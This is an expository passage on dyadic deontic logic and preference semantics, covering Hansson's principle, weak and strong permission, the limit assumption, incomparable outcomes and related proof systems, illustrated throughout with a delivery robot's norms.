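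It would be a mistake to say that anything at least as good as an obligatory action is also obligatory. You ought to return a borrowed car on time. Returning it on time, washed and with a full tank, is better, but you don't have to do that. Hansson's principle compares failures instead:

If p is obligatory, and failing to do q is at least as bad as failing to do p, then q is obligatory.

For example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk. The principle doesn't make washing the car a duty, because one way of failing to return it washed is to return it unwashed, which is much less bad than keeping it.

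If an act is obligatory, so is any other act whose omission would be at least as bad. This is equivalent to the principle that anything at least as good as something permitted is also permitted. Suppose p is permitted and q is at least as good as p, but q is forbidden. Then avoiding q is obligatory. Doing p is at least as bad as doing q, so avoiding p is obligatory too, which contradicts the assumption that p is permitted.

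The principle doesn't determine how much is permitted. Hansson proves that for a finite set of actions ranked transitively and completely, any notion of obligation that obeys the principle and makes at least one thing obligatory amounts to a cut-off. An action is obligatory exactly when failing to do it is no better than some fixed level. Osherson and Weinstein accept a very similar principle, yet their system makes a slightly better arrival time obligatory. So whether an action can go beyond duty depends on the level of the cut-off.

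The ranking of actions can come from a ranking of outcomes. One of Hansson's methods gives each action a weighted average of the values of its best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose (a) to (d) have values of 10, 9, 4 and 0 for how well they meet the norms and the operator's mild preference for punctuality. Pavement trips are quick and arrive on time. With equal weights and a cut-off of 2, the results are:

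| Requirement | Outcomes that fail it | Value of failing | Obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay off the pavement | (c), (d) | 2 | yes |
| stay off the pavement or keep silent | (c) | 4 | no |
| stay off the pavement and be on time | (b), (c), (d) | 4.5 | no |
| be on time | (b) | 9 | no |

The second row, the robot's version of Ross's paradox, is no longer an obligation, but the numbers have to be chosen carefully. A cut-off of 4 would make it an obligation again. A cut-off of 5 would make even a contradiction obligatory, since every outcome violates a contradiction and the average of 10 and 0 is 5.

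Other ways of ranking actions do worse. If only the best outcome of each action counts, inheritance holds again and leads to Ross's paradox. If only the worst outcome counts, anything that entails an obligatory action is itself obligatory, so if you must return a car, you must also return it washed and refuelled. The weighted average avoids both results, but Hansson finds its axioms too complicated. He concludes that a semantics as simple as the standard one, but without its implausible consequences, has yet to be found.

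The principle itself also has apparent counterexamples. In a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, two children are in deadly danger, and you can do nothing, save one child and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large. Saving only one seems wrong because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. But saving one also seems better than doing nothing, which would make a forbidden option better than a permitted one. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) accepts these judgements and adds a conditional permission: if you are not going to save both, you may save just one. Some philosophers reject the common assumption that wrong acts are always morally worse than permissible ones, and anyone who agrees with them must also reject Hansson's principle. No single threshold on the ranking fits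 the case either, because what is permitted depends partly on how much each option requires the person choosing it to sacrifice.

### Weak and strong permission

Under the definition used so far, something is permitted if it happens in at least one of the best outcomes. Logicians call this weak permission. The robot is weakly permitted to give no warning, because it gives none in the outcome where it keeps to the road and arrives on time, which is among the best. But it also gives none in (d), the worst outcome. Something can therefore be weakly permitted even if one way of doing it violates every norm on the list.

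Li, in *Deontic Sufficiency in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, studies a stronger notion that reverses the definition of obligation:

S(B | A), "given A, B is sufficient", is true when every outcome with both A and B is one of the best A-outcomes.

Taking the road is sufficient for the robot, because both road trips, (a) and (b), are best. Being on time is not sufficient, because the pavement trips are also on time but are not among the best.

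Li's main example is a professor who has to carry exam papers to class and doesn't know whether it will rain. The worst outcome is rain without an umbrella, and the other three combinations tie for best. Taking an umbrella isn't obligatory, because one of the best outcomes is a dry day without one. But taking one is sufficient, because both outcomes with an umbrella are among the best. This explains why a cautious person takes one. Given that the day is dry, taking an umbrella and leaving it at home are both sufficient, and neither is obligatory.

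Strong permission also fits how people offer choices. "You may have cake or coffee" normally means that you may have cake and you may have coffee. Strong permission supports that inference, because if every outcome with cake or coffee is best, so is every outcome with cake and every outcome with coffee. Weak permission doesn't, because the best outcomes might all have coffee and no cake.

Strong permission survives any added condition, because an outcome that is at least as good as every A-outcome is also at least as good as those that remain when a condition rules some out. It also survives any added detail about the action, which makes it hard to obtain. If taking the road is sufficient, then so is taking the road and running over a cyclist, provided the model contains such an outcome. A sensible ranking would put that outcome below the best, so "take the road" would not be sufficient.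 A designer who wants to give a robot strong permissions therefore has to describe the permitted behaviour in detail.

Breaking a tie can remove permissions of both kinds. If the operator ranks (a) above (b), being late is no longer weakly permitted. Taking the road is still obligatory but no longer sufficient, because the robot also has to be on time.

### Letting another criterion choose

When several outcomes tie for best under the norms, the robot can choose among them by another criterion, such as its reward, without violating anything. Outcome (a) earns more reward than (b), so a robot that first satisfies the norms and then maximises reward will deliver on time. If roadworks make (a) impossible, it delivers late and has still done nothing wrong. If the operator had written punctuality into the ranking, the same late delivery would have counted as second best, as warning people on the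 pavement does.

The more finely the norms rank outcomes, the less room an agent has to choose by reward. If only one outcome is best, reward has no effect on the choice, and exact ties are rare among values that an agent has estimated from experience. If the norms instead accept any outcome above a threshold, reward can affect more choices, and may even lead the agent to pick the worse of two acceptable outcomes.

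Some ties are oversights. When a ranking comes from a list of criteria, two outcomes that meet the same criteria tie, even if the designer never compared them. The robot's list covers only the pavement and warnings, so a careful trip by road ties with one that passes a school at full speed. If the faster trip earns more reward, the robot will choose it.

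## What does a norm require when no outcome is best?

A tie gives the delivery robot several best outcomes to choose from, but a ranking can also have no best outcome. Suppose the robot has to cross a square where people are walking, and its designer ranks crossings only by clearance, the distance the robot keeps from the nearest person, with more clearance always better. To keep the example simple, the square has no edge, so any clearance from zero upwards is possible. For every crossing there is then another with more clearance, so none of them is best.

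B is obligatory given A when every best A-outcome is a B-outcome. If there are no best A-outcomes, no outcome can violate this condition, so every B is obligatory. The robot therefore ought to keep more than five metres away from people, to keep less than five metres away, and to run someone over. Yet nothing is permitted, because B is permitted only if at least one best A-outcome is a B-outcome.

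The problem can arise under one condition but not under another that differs only in having "at most" instead of "less than". Given that the robot keeps at most five metres away, the best crossings are those at exactly five metres, so it ought to keep exactly that distance. Given that it keeps less than five metres away, everything is obligatory again because no crossing is best: 4.99 metres is better than 4.9, 4.999 is better than 4.99, and so on.

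Parent, in *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F*, shows that the logic loses one axiom when possible conditions need not have a best outcome: if A is possible, whatever is obligatory given A is also permitted given A. The theorems of system E, which lacks this axiom, are the formulas that hold for every ranking. The theorems of system F, which includes it, are the formulas that hold for every ranking in which each possible condition has a best outcome.

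Grossi, van der Hoek and Kuijer (2022), in *Reasoning about general preference relations*, suggest reading "everything is obligatory" as a warning that the ranking yields no specific recommendation. An agent would then aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one, though the paper leaves open how to choose it. A person might recognize the warning, but a program that checks only whether running someone over is obligatory will get the answer yes. To detect the warning, the program would first have to check whether a contradiction is obligatory, which happens only when the set of best outcomes is empty.

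### The limit assumption

The usual solution is to assume that every possible condition has a best outcome. Lewis called this the limit assumption. In *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, Parent distinguishes four versions of it, which combine two choices. The first is whether "best" means optimal (at least as good as every available alternative) or maximal (no available alternative is strictly better). The second is whether a best outcome only has to exist (limitedness) or every outcome that isn't best must also be strictly worse than a best one (smoothness).

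| | "Best" means optimal | "Best" means maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Limitedness | If A is possible, some A-outcome is optimal among the A-outcomes | If A is possible, some A-outcome is maximal among the A-outcomes |
| Smoothness | Every A-outcome is optimal among the A-outcomes or strictly worse than one that is | Every A-outcome is maximal among the A-outcomes or strictly worse than one that is |

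Smoothness implies limitedness when both use the same definition of "best". The optimal version of each condition also implies the maximal version, because every optimal outcome is maximal.

The reverse implications require assumptions about the ranking. If the ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of outcomes, then maximal outcomes are also optimal and the two columns are equivalent. If it is transitive, optimal limitedness implies optimal smoothness. Let z be an optimal A-outcome and x an A-outcome that is not optimal. Then there is some A-outcome y such that x is not at least as good as y. But z is at least as good as y, so if x were at least as good as z, transitivity would make x at least as good as y, which is a contradiction. So z is strictly better than x. All four versions therefore coincide when the ranking is both complete and transitive.

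When a ranking is not transitive, fulfilling one obligation can remove another, even with only three outcomes. Suppose a designer ranks a robot's route through the park above the road, and the road above an alley, but never compares the park with the alley. Only the park route is maximal, so the robot ought to take it. The park and the alley are both free of traffic, but only the park is well lit, so the robot ought to take a traffic-free route and a well-lit one. Now add the condition that it takes a traffic-free route. Only the park and the alley are left, and neither is ranked above the other, so the robot no longer has to take a well-lit route.

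Maximal limitedness holds here, since every set of these routes has a maximal member. Maximal smoothness fails, because the alley is not maximal and the park, the only maximal route, isn't ranked above it. Parent shows that maximal smoothness is enough to prevent such cases. It guarantees cautious monotony, the principle that if B and C are both obligatory given A, then C is still obligatory given A and B.

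Parent also proves that with finitely many outcomes, a transitive ranking always satisfies both maximal versions, and a complete and transitive one satisfies all four. So a designer who scores a finite list of outcomes with numbers will always have an optimal one. A finite list can still lack an optimal outcome if some of its outcomes are incomparable.

### Should every condition have a best outcome?

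Lewis rejected the assumption that some world always ranks best, at first mainly in connection with counterfactuals, which he analysed by ranking worlds by their similarity to the actual one. In his example, we suppose that a printed line slightly less than an inch long had been longer than an inch. A world where the line is 1.1 inches long is more similar to ours than one where it is 1.2 inches long, but there is no smallest length above one inch, so no world is most similar. Both the supposition and the ranking are legitimate, so a logic that excludes them is too narrow. The same reasoning applies to the norm "keep less than five metres away".

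The main argument for the limit assumption is simplicity. "True in all the best outcomes" is easy to understand and compute, while the alternatives are cumbersome. Kaufmann (2017), in *The Limit Assumption*, describes a long-running disagreement over whether this simplification leaves out anything important. Defenders think it accounts for nearly all of what people say with "must" and "if". Lewis worried that it would not account for the full range, and Kratzer followed him.

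Designers have another reason to want the assumption, because they choose the ranking. If clearance beyond ten metres makes no practical difference to anyone's safety, a designer can rank all crossings with more clearance than that as tied, and the best set is no longer empty. This doesn't answer Lewis, who wanted a logic that fits whatever ranking people actually have.

### A rule that doesn't need a best outcome

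Lewis's own truth condition doesn't mention best outcomes, and Danielsson and van Fraassen used the same idea. It can be restated so that it also applies when some outcomes are incomparable:

B is obligatory given A when B holds in some A-outcome and in every A-outcome at least as good as that one.

Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, describes such an outcome as a threshold. B holds at the threshold and at every A-outcome ranked at least as high. When the ranking is transitive and every possible condition has an optimal outcome, any optimal A-outcome can serve as the threshold. The rule then agrees with the definition in terms of best outcomes.

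On the endless square, a crossing with six metres of clearance is a threshold for "more than five metres", because every crossing at least as good has at least six metres of clearance. So the robot ought to keep more than five metres away. There is no threshold for "less than five metres", because every such crossing has better alternatives with more than five. The robot therefore no longer has the contradictory obligation or an obligation to run someone over.

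But the argument for five metres works for any other number, so for every k, the robot ought to keep more than k metres away. It can fulfil any finite number of these obligations by exceeding the largest k among them, but no crossing fulfils them all. For example, a robot that keeps 100 metres away violates the obligation to keep more than 100 metres away. Keeping exactly 100 metres away is also forbidden, because every crossing at 101 metres or more avoids it. The same is true of every other exact distance, so the robot has to cross at some distance, but every particular distance is forbidden.

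This describes the ranking accurately, because whatever the robot does, it could have done better. The "more than k metres" obligations still separate good crossings from bad ones. A crossing with one metre of clearance violates every obligation that a crossing with 100 metres violates, plus others. The old definition made all the crossings equally wrong.

The rule doesn't work, though, as a norm for someone to follow or enforce. Each obligation can be met on its own, as the principle that "ought" implies "can" requires, but they can't all be met together. A monitor that raised an alarm at any violation would therefore raise one at every crossing, however careful. The rule clearly improves the logic, but the designer still needs another way to decide when a crossing is good enough.

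Goble proves that, under the new rule, adding the limit assumption makes no new formula valid if rankings are complete and transitive. Lewis had already shown this with a different proof, and Loewer and Belzer make the same observation about one of his systems in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*. The reason, roughly, is that a single formula mentions only finitely many statements, which sort the outcomes into finitely many kinds, and a finite ranking of kinds always has a top.

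Kocurek's *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?* examines a related theory of conditionals that relies on the limit assumption. Whether a sound proof system can derive everything that follows from every set of premises, including infinite ones, depends on how the theory states that assumption. One common formulation allows no such system, but a closely related one does.

The exact statement matters for another reason when the ranking is incomplete. Suppose the robot can also wait at the edge of the crowd, and the designer has never compared waiting with crossing. Waiting is then the only maximal outcome, because nothing is ranked above it, while for every crossing there is a better crossing. Under the definition in terms of maximal outcomes, the robot ought to wait, even though the designer never ranked waiting above any crossing.

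Kratzer's rule for "must" gives a more sensible result. It makes B obligatory given A if, for every A-outcome u, there is an A-outcome v at least as good as u such that B holds in every A-outcome at least as good as v. No improvement on a crossing leads to waiting, so waiting is not obligatory. Instead, for every k, the robot ought to wait or keep more than k metres away.

Kaufmann shows that linguists often use the wrong limit assumption when they replace Kratzer's rule with the simpler definition. The most common version requires only that some available outcome has no better alternative. Waiting meets that requirement here, but the two rules still disagree. Maximal smoothness would exclude this case, since no crossing is maximal or worse than a maximal outcome. Parent proves that the two rules agree for transitive rankings that satisfy maximal smoothness. Kaufmann concludes that the correct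 limit assumption depends on the ranking and on the rule that someone wants to simplify.

### Cycles of betterness

A best set can also be empty with only a few outcomes, if the ranking is circular. In an example from Grossi and colleagues, Bob has to order food for a group of friends and ought to order the best. A majority prefers pizza to curry, a majority prefers curry to fries, and a majority prefers fries to pizza. A majority also prefers each of these three to burgers.

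Reasonable people can produce such a cycle. Suppose one of three friends ranks pizza first, then curry, then fries. Another ranks curry first, then fries, then pizza. The third ranks fries first, then pizza, then curry. The group then prefers pizza to curry, curry to fries, and fries to pizza, each by two to one.

Every option loses to some other option, so none is best. Under the original definition, Bob has no coherent obligations, and so no real duty to avoid burgers. The threshold rule does not help much, because it forbids all four options. Pizza is a threshold for "no curry", because only pizza itself and fries are at least as good as pizza. Similarly, curry is a threshold for "no fries", and fries are a threshold for "no pizza". All three are thresholds for "no burgers". Bob can't fulfil these four obligations together, although the robot on the square could fulfil any finite number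 of its obligations together.

One repair counts an outcome as at least as good as another if a chain of comparisons leads from the first to the second, with each outcome in the chain at least as good as the next. Parent reports that Sven Ove Hansson settled on this method in 2009 after considering four. A chain leads from pizza to curry to fries and back to pizza, so the three now tie. No chain leads from burgers to any of them, so Bob may order any of the three but must not order burgers.

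Grossi and colleagues use a different construction that gives the same result here. They call a set of outcomes retentive if nothing outside it is strictly better than anything inside it. An outcome is acceptable if it belongs to a minimal retentive set, which is one that contains no smaller non-empty retentive set. Pizza, curry and fries together form the only minimal retentive set, since dropping any of them would leave an option outside the set that is better than one inside it. Grossi and colleagues prove that a finite, non-empty set of options always contains an acceptable one.

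The two repairs give different results when outcomes tie. Under the five-minute tolerance for arrival times, eight minutes late ties with four minutes late, and four minutes late ties with on time, but eight minutes late ranks strictly below on time. Chains of comparisons make eight minutes late as good as on time. With enough four-minute steps, a delivery could be a day late and still count as best. Acceptability depends only on strict comparisons, so of these three arrivals it counts only on time and four minutes late as best. This makes it the better choice for a ranking with both cycles and tolerances.

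A drawback of acceptability is that a designer who adopts it has to give up an axiom of System E. If the pizza place is closed, curry beats both remaining options and becomes obligatory. Fries were permitted before and are now forbidden, although nobody's opinion of them has changed. They were acceptable only because they beat pizza, which beats curry. So "given no pizza, order curry" is true, but "order pizza or curry" is not obligatory overall. With the axiom, the second would follow from the first. The definitions in terms of optimal and maximal outcomes both respect the axiom.

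Grossi and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, on which an outcome is "unmatched" if no other outcome is at least as good. This can suit boxing, where a single defeat ends an unbeaten record, but it would define the robot's norms poorly. Road trips (a) and (b) tie for best, so neither is unmatched, and the set of best outcomes would be empty just because of the tie. The paper works out the logic of all four definitions for rankings with and without transitivity, completeness and ties. It gives axioms from which all valid inferences can be derived in every case but one, and proves that no such axioms exist in the remaining case.

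If a ranking is transitive, it contains no cycles, and neither repair changes which outcomes count as maximal. The endless square therefore still has no best crossing, however the designer treats chains.

### Policies with no maximum

For an agent that learns from reward, the same problem arises when no policy has the highest expected total reward. Discounting prevents this in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. There are finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, and by a standard theorem, one of them does at least as well as every other policy, including those that use randomness or memory. The four-outcome delivery task also always has a reward-maximising policy, because it is finite and ends after a few steps.

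There may again be no best policy when an agent can take unlimited steps without discounting. Suppose an agent earns a prize of 1 − 1/n if it stops at step n, and nothing if it never stops. Stopping at step 10 earns 0.9, and stopping at step 100 earns 0.99. Whenever the agent plans to stop, stopping one step later would earn more. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because an average of prizes below 1 is also below 1. This differs from a constraint that no policy can meet, because some policy meets any target below 1, even though none reaches 1.

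For every k, the threshold rule obliges this agent to stop later than step k. It also obliges the agent to stop eventually, so the agent can't fulfil all its obligations. Worse, an agent that tried to do better at every step would always have a reason to wait once more, so it would never stop. It would earn nothing, which is the lowest possible reward and the same as for stopping at step 1.

If the prize is multiplied by 0.9 at every step, stopping at step n is worth 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 1/n). This peaks at step 4, at about 0.49, so there is a reward-maximising policy again. Discounting doesn't help when an agent chooses among infinitely many actions in a single step. If the robot sets its clearance only once, and a clearance of n metres earns 1 − 1/n, there is no delay to penalise, so there is still no best action.

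The standard remedy is for the designer to pick a small tolerance ε and accept any near-best policy, meaning one whose expected total reward is within ε of the least upper bound, the smallest number that no policy exceeds. Such a policy exists for every positive ε if the bound is finite. With a tolerance of 0.01, the stopping agent may stop at any step from 100 onwards. Suppose the agent doesn't randomise and its obligations are whatever all the near-best policies have in common. Then it ought not to stop before step 100 and it ought to stop eventually, and it can do both.

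Permitting near-best policies causes the same problem as the five-minute tolerance. Given that the agent stops by step 120, the highest available prize is about 0.992, so any prize of at least about 0.982 is near-best. Stopping at step 55 is then permitted, even though stopping by step 120 was itself permitted and the agent was obliged not to stop before step 100. The designer can keep the cut-off at 0.99 under every condition, but then no policy would reach it given that the agent stops by step 50.

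The remedy also requires numerical values, whereas the logic required only a ranking. If the designer values each crossing at its clearance in metres, the values have no upper bound and no crossing is near-best. If a clearance of n metres is instead worth 1 − 1/n, the least upper bound is 1, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires at least ten metres. Both scales rank crossings with a clearance of one metre or more in the same order, so what the norm requires now depends partly on the choice of scale.

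In practice, a square has edges and a robot can distinguish only finitely many distances, so a best crossing exists. But if more clearance is always better, the norm permits only the crossing with the largest clearance the robot can manage. The robot would have to keep to the far wall even if the nearest pedestrian were already fifty metres away.

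## What does a norm require when some outcomes cannot be compared?

In the square example, the designer never compared waiting with crossing. A ranking has gaps like this when nobody has considered a pair of outcomes, or when the people who set the norms disagree about how to rank them.

Suppose the delivery robot's parcel contains medicine. The town council ranks the four outcomes as before: (a) and (b) tie for best, (c) comes next and (d) is worst. The hospital cares only about whether the parcel arrives on time, so it ranks (a), (c) and (d) equally and puts the late delivery, (b), below them. The designer counts one outcome as at least as good as another only if both authorities do. Outcome (a) is then better than each of the others, and (c) is better than (d). But (b) is incomparable with both (c) and (d), because the council ranks (b) above them and the hospital ranks it below them.

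These gaps do not matter while (a) is available, because (a) is at least as good as every other outcome. The robot therefore ought to keep to the road and arrive on time. Suppose roadworks rule out (a), and a new loudspeaker that switches on automatically on the pavement rules out (d). The robot can then either deliver late by road or take the pavement, warn people and arrive on time.

### Optimal and maximal outcomes

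Here x ≥ y means that x is at least as good as y, and x > y means that x is strictly better than y, that is, x ≥ y but not y ≥ x. An available outcome x is optimal if x ≥ y for every available y, and maximal if no available y satisfies y > x.

Every optimal outcome is maximal, and the converse holds if the ranking is complete. To prove the converse, let x be maximal and y be any other available outcome. By completeness, x ≥ y or y ≥ x. If y ≥ x, then x ≥ y as well, since otherwise y would be strictly better than x. So x ≥ y in both cases, and x is optimal.

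Optimal outcomes always tie with one another, whereas two maximal outcomes may be tied or incomparable. As Parent points out, Bengt Hansson defined his dyadic systems with maximal outcomes, but Spohn used optimal ones when he found axioms for the strongest of them. This change did not affect his result, because that system assumes that any two outcomes can be compared.

### One case under four rules

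With only (b) and (c) available, the choice of definition matters a great deal.

If "best" means optimal, the robot has no best outcome, since neither (b) nor (c) is at least as good as the other. Everything is then obligatory and nothing is permitted, as on the square, but here two outcomes are enough to cause the problem.

If "best" means maximal, both outcomes are best, because neither has a better alternative. The robot ought to do only what (b) and (c) have in common. It ought to deliver the parcel, and it ought to keep to the road or warn people. It may choose either route.

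Under the threshold rule, (b) is a threshold for everything true in it, including "take the road", because no other available outcome is at least as good as (b). Likewise, (c) is a threshold for "take the pavement". Taking the road and taking the pavement are therefore each obligatory. But the robot has no obligation to do both at once, because there is no outcome in which it does both, and it has no obligation to run anyone over.

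The fourth rule, which Parent names after Burgess, Boutilier and Lamarre, has the same form as Kratzer's rule for "must". For each available outcome, it requires a threshold at or above that outcome, whereas the threshold rule requires only one threshold. Starting from (c), "take the road" fails because the only outcome at least as good is (c) itself, where the robot is on the pavement. "Take the pavement" fails from (b) for the same reason, since the robot is on the road there. Anything true in both (b) and (c) passes from both starting points.

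| Rule | Take the road | Take the pavement | Keep to the road or warn people | Run someone over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden |
| Maximality | optional | optional | obligatory | forbidden |
| Threshold | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory | forbidden |
| Burgess-Boutilier-Lamarre | optional | optional | obligatory | forbidden |

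Parent proves that part of this pattern is general. Anything obligatory under the Burgess-Boutilier-Lamarre rule is also obligatory under the maximality rule and, if every outcome is at least as good as itself, under the threshold rule. Anything obligatory under the threshold rule is also obligatory under the optimality rule. So the Burgess-Boutilier-Lamarre rule is the most cautious of the four. It appeals to logicians because it supports fairly strong principles of reasoning without requiring the limit assumption or a complete ranking.

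### Gaps and ties

Under the maximality rule, the robot would have the same obligations if (b) and (c) were tied. In general, a designer could replace every gap in a ranking with a tie without changing which outcomes are maximal. Maximality depends only on which outcomes are strictly better than others, and replacing gaps with ties doesn't change that.

The difference appears when one of the options improves. Suppose the robot finds a way to deliver by road a minute earlier, though still late, and call this trip (b+). The hospital slightly prefers (b+) to (b) and the council doesn't mind, so (b+) is better than (b). But the hospital still prefers (c) to (b+), and the council still prefers (b+) to (c), so (b+) and (c) still cannot be compared and the robot may choose either route.

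If (b) and (c) had been tied, the extra minute would have made (b+) strictly better than (c), and the norm would have required the robot to take the road. From (b+) ≥ (b) and (b) ≥ (c), transitivity gives (b+) ≥ (c). If (c) ≥ (b+) were also true, then (b) ≥ (c) would give (b) ≥ (b+), which is false because (b+) is strictly better than (b).

Philosophers test for incomparability by slightly improving one of two options when neither is better than the other. If neither is better after the improvement, the two were not tied. A designer can ask the people who set the norms whether a one-minute improvement would change their minds. A large enough improvement can make the options comparable. For example, a punctual road trip would be outcome (a), which both authorities rank at least as high as (c).

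The test relies on transitivity, which some ties lack. *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation* (Parent, 2024) describes a series of holidays in Australia that each include a visit to the dentist. The pain increases too little from one holiday to the next to notice, so neighbouring holidays tie, but by the last holiday the pain is excruciating. The first holiday with a $100 bonus is better than the first without it, but is arguably incomparable with the last.

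Somewhere in this series there must be two tied neighbours such that the bonus holiday is better than the first but not better than the second. If we treat the bonus holiday as an improvement on the first neighbour, the test wrongly implies that the two neighbours are not tied. Hans Rott avoids this by counting two outcomes as tied only if exactly the same outcomes are better than each of them and exactly the same outcomes are worse. The test is then always right, but Parent replies that this definition makes the Australian example impossible to describe.

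The example also casts doubt on the maximality rule. Nothing is better than the excruciating last holiday, so it is maximal, and the rule makes "you ought to take the holiday with the bonus" false. Parent considers a stricter condition, Richard Bradley's strong maximality, which excludes an outcome if anything is better than some outcome linked to it by a chain of ties. Such a chain links the last holiday to the first, and the first holiday with a bonus is better than the first without one, so only the bonus holiday remains.

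Unlike ordinary maximality, this condition treats gaps and ties differently. Suppose (d) is available again alongside (b) and (c). When (b) cannot be compared with either (c) or (d), both (b) and (c) are strongly maximal. If (b) instead tied with both, while (c) was still better than (d), a chain of ties would connect all three outcomes, including (d), which is worse than (c). No outcome would then be strongly maximal, and everything would be obligatory again.

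### Doing what is permitted

Suppose the loudspeaker no longer switches on automatically, so the robot can choose between (b), (c) and (d). Under the maximality rule, (b) and (c) are best, so the robot ought to keep to the road or warn people. It may keep silent, since it is silent in (b).

If we add the condition that the robot keeps silent, only (b) and (d) remain. They are incomparable, so both are maximal, and the robot may take the pavement without a warning. Keeping silent was permitted, yet it has removed the robot's obligation to keep to the road or warn people.

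This violates the restricted rule for strengthening a condition, which logicians call rational monotony: if B is permitted given A, and C is obligatory given A, then C is obligatory given A and B. Parent's countermodel has the same structure as the robot's ranking, with three outcomes. The first is better than the second, and the third cannot be compared with either.

The failure matters for an agent that decides in stages. If the robot must choose its loudspeaker setting at the depot, it can choose silence, which is permitted, and then the pavement, which is permitted given silence. These two permitted steps lead to (d), which was forbidden at the start because (c) was better. The robot can avoid this by choosing a complete trip at the depot and keeping to it, or by continuing to rule out whatever was forbidden at the start.

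Whether a transitive ranking is enough to guarantee the principle depends on the rule:

| Rule | Transitive ranking | Transitive and complete ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | holds | holds |
| Maximality | can fail | holds |
| Threshold | holds | holds |
| Burgess-Boutilier-Lamarre | can fail | holds |

The proof for the optimality rule starts with an optimal A-outcome z that is also a B-outcome, which exists because B is permitted given A. Let x be any optimal outcome among those with both A and B. Then x is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as every A-outcome. By transitivity, x is at least as good as every A-outcome, so x is an optimal A-outcome and C is true in it.

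In the robot's case, though, the two rules that preserve rational monotony do so by denying permission to stay silent. The optimality rule permits nothing, and the threshold rule forbids silence because (c) is a threshold for warning people. A designer who wants both rational monotony and a real choice of routes has to add the missing comparisons between outcomes.

Gaps also make it impossible to infer the ranking from what is permitted. Lewis proposed treating A as at least as good as B when A is permitted given "A or B". The maximality rule permits (d) in a choice between (d) and (b), and (b) in a choice between (b) and (c), but it forbids (d) in a choice between (d) and (c). So preference in Lewis's sense is not transitive here, even though the underlying ranking is.

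### Which principles survive

To find out how gaps affect reasoning in general, logicians look for a proof system that derives exactly what follows in every ranking of a given kind. They call such a system sound and complete, where "complete" is unrelated to complete rankings. In a paper on maximality and optimality, Parent proved such results for smooth rankings, in which every outcome that isn't best is worse than one that is. Parent's later survey combined them with results for other rankings. System G in the table is system F with rational monotony added.

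| Condition on the ranking | "Best" means maximal | "Best" means optimal |
|---|---|---|
| none | E | E |
| every possible condition has a best outcome | F | F |
| smooth | F with cautious monotony | F with cautious monotony |
| smooth and transitive | F with cautious monotony | G |
| smooth, transitive and complete | G | G |

In the first three rows, requiring the ranking to be complete would change nothing. For maximal outcomes, this is because treating outcomes that cannot be compared as tied makes any ranking complete without changing its obligations. But the added ties can make a transitive ranking intransitive. In the robot's ranking, (b) would tie with both (c) and (d), although (c) is better than (d). This is why requiring both transitivity and completeness adds a principle that requiring either alone does not.

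With optimal outcomes, completeness makes no difference even in the last two rows, because the limit assumption already excludes the robot's problem. If every possible condition has an optimal outcome, then so does the condition "(b) or (c)", and one of the two must therefore be at least as good as the other.

Parent concludes that the difference between the two definitions matters less than one might expect. This is true for the general principles, which must hold in every ranking of the relevant kind. But a designer usually works with one particular ranking, where the choice of definition can determine whether the robot has two permitted routes or none.

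The survey left open what transitivity adds under the optimality rule without a limit assumption. Goble had conjectured that it adds the principles of rational monotony and transitivity of preference in Lewis's sense. Parent reports that Grossi and colleagues have since proved this.

Parent's 2024 paper asks what happens if transitivity is weakened instead of dropped. It studies four weaker conditions:

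- Quasi-transitivity requires only strict betterness to be transitive.
- Acyclicity rules out cycles in which every step is a strict improvement.
- Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle with at least one strict improvement in it. Someone whose preferences meet this condition can't be led through a series of trades back to what they started with, but with less money.
- The interval order condition requires that every outcome be at least as good as itself, and that if x ≥ y and z ≥ w, then x ≥ w or z ≥ y.

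Adding any of the first three leaves E, F, and F with cautious monotony unchanged, whether "best" means maximal or strongly maximal.

An interval order treats each outcome as an interval on a line, and one outcome is strictly better than another when its interval lies entirely above the other's. The five-minute tolerance for arrival times produces such an order. Any two intervals either overlap or lie one above the other, so the ranking has ties but no gaps. Interval orders do change the logic, because under the maximality rule they validate disjunctive rationality, the principle that if C is obligatory given "A or B", then C is obligatory given A or C is obligatory given B.

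This principle can fail when the ranking has gaps. Suppose the designer has never compared pavement trips with tram trips, but ranks warning people above silence on the pavement, and having a ticket above not having one on the tram. The robot then ought to warn people if it takes the pavement and have a ticket if it takes the tram. But it has room for only a loudspeaker or a ticket. Given that it carries the loudspeaker, it can take the pavement with a warning or the tram without a ticket. These outcomes are incomparable, so it may ride the tram without a ticket. Given that it carries the ticket, it can take the pavement in silence or the tram with a ticket. These are also incomparable, so it may take the pavement in silence. The original obligation therefore doesn't hold in either case.

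For finite interval orders, Parent shows that F with disjunctive rationality proves exactly the valid formulas, and that a program can decide whether a formula is valid. Rational monotony can still fail, as it did for the late robot with the five-minute tolerance. If "best" means strongly maximal and every possible condition has a best outcome, rational monotony also holds for interval orders, and the logic is G.

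### A conflict of obligations or a free choice?

Under the maximality rule, the gap between (b) and (c) leaves the robot a free choice, while under the threshold rule it creates a conflict of obligations. Goble uses the threshold rule because it allows such conflicts. Under the optimality rule, a conflict leads to what Parent calls deontic explosion. If the robot ought to take the road and also ought not to, the logic combines these into an obligation to both take it and not take it. A contradiction implies everything, so by inheritance everything is obligatory. Goble's logic P keeps inheritance but drops the rule that combines two obligations into one.

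A second paper, *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble, 2004), represents a conflict more directly. Goble keeps the authorities' rankings separate, each as its own normative standard, instead of merging them into one ranking with gaps. He then distinguishes two senses of "ought". Something ought to be so in the indefinite sense if at least one standard requires it, and in the core sense if every standard does.

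When only (b) and (c) are available, the council's standard requires whatever is true in (b), and the hospital's requires whatever is true in (c). In the indefinite sense, the robot ought to take the road and ought to take the pavement, as under the threshold rule. In the core sense, it is required to do only what the two trips have in common, as under the maximality rule. We can keep both readings of the gap, using the indefinite sense to work out whether somebody will have a complaint and the core sense to work out what everyone agrees on.

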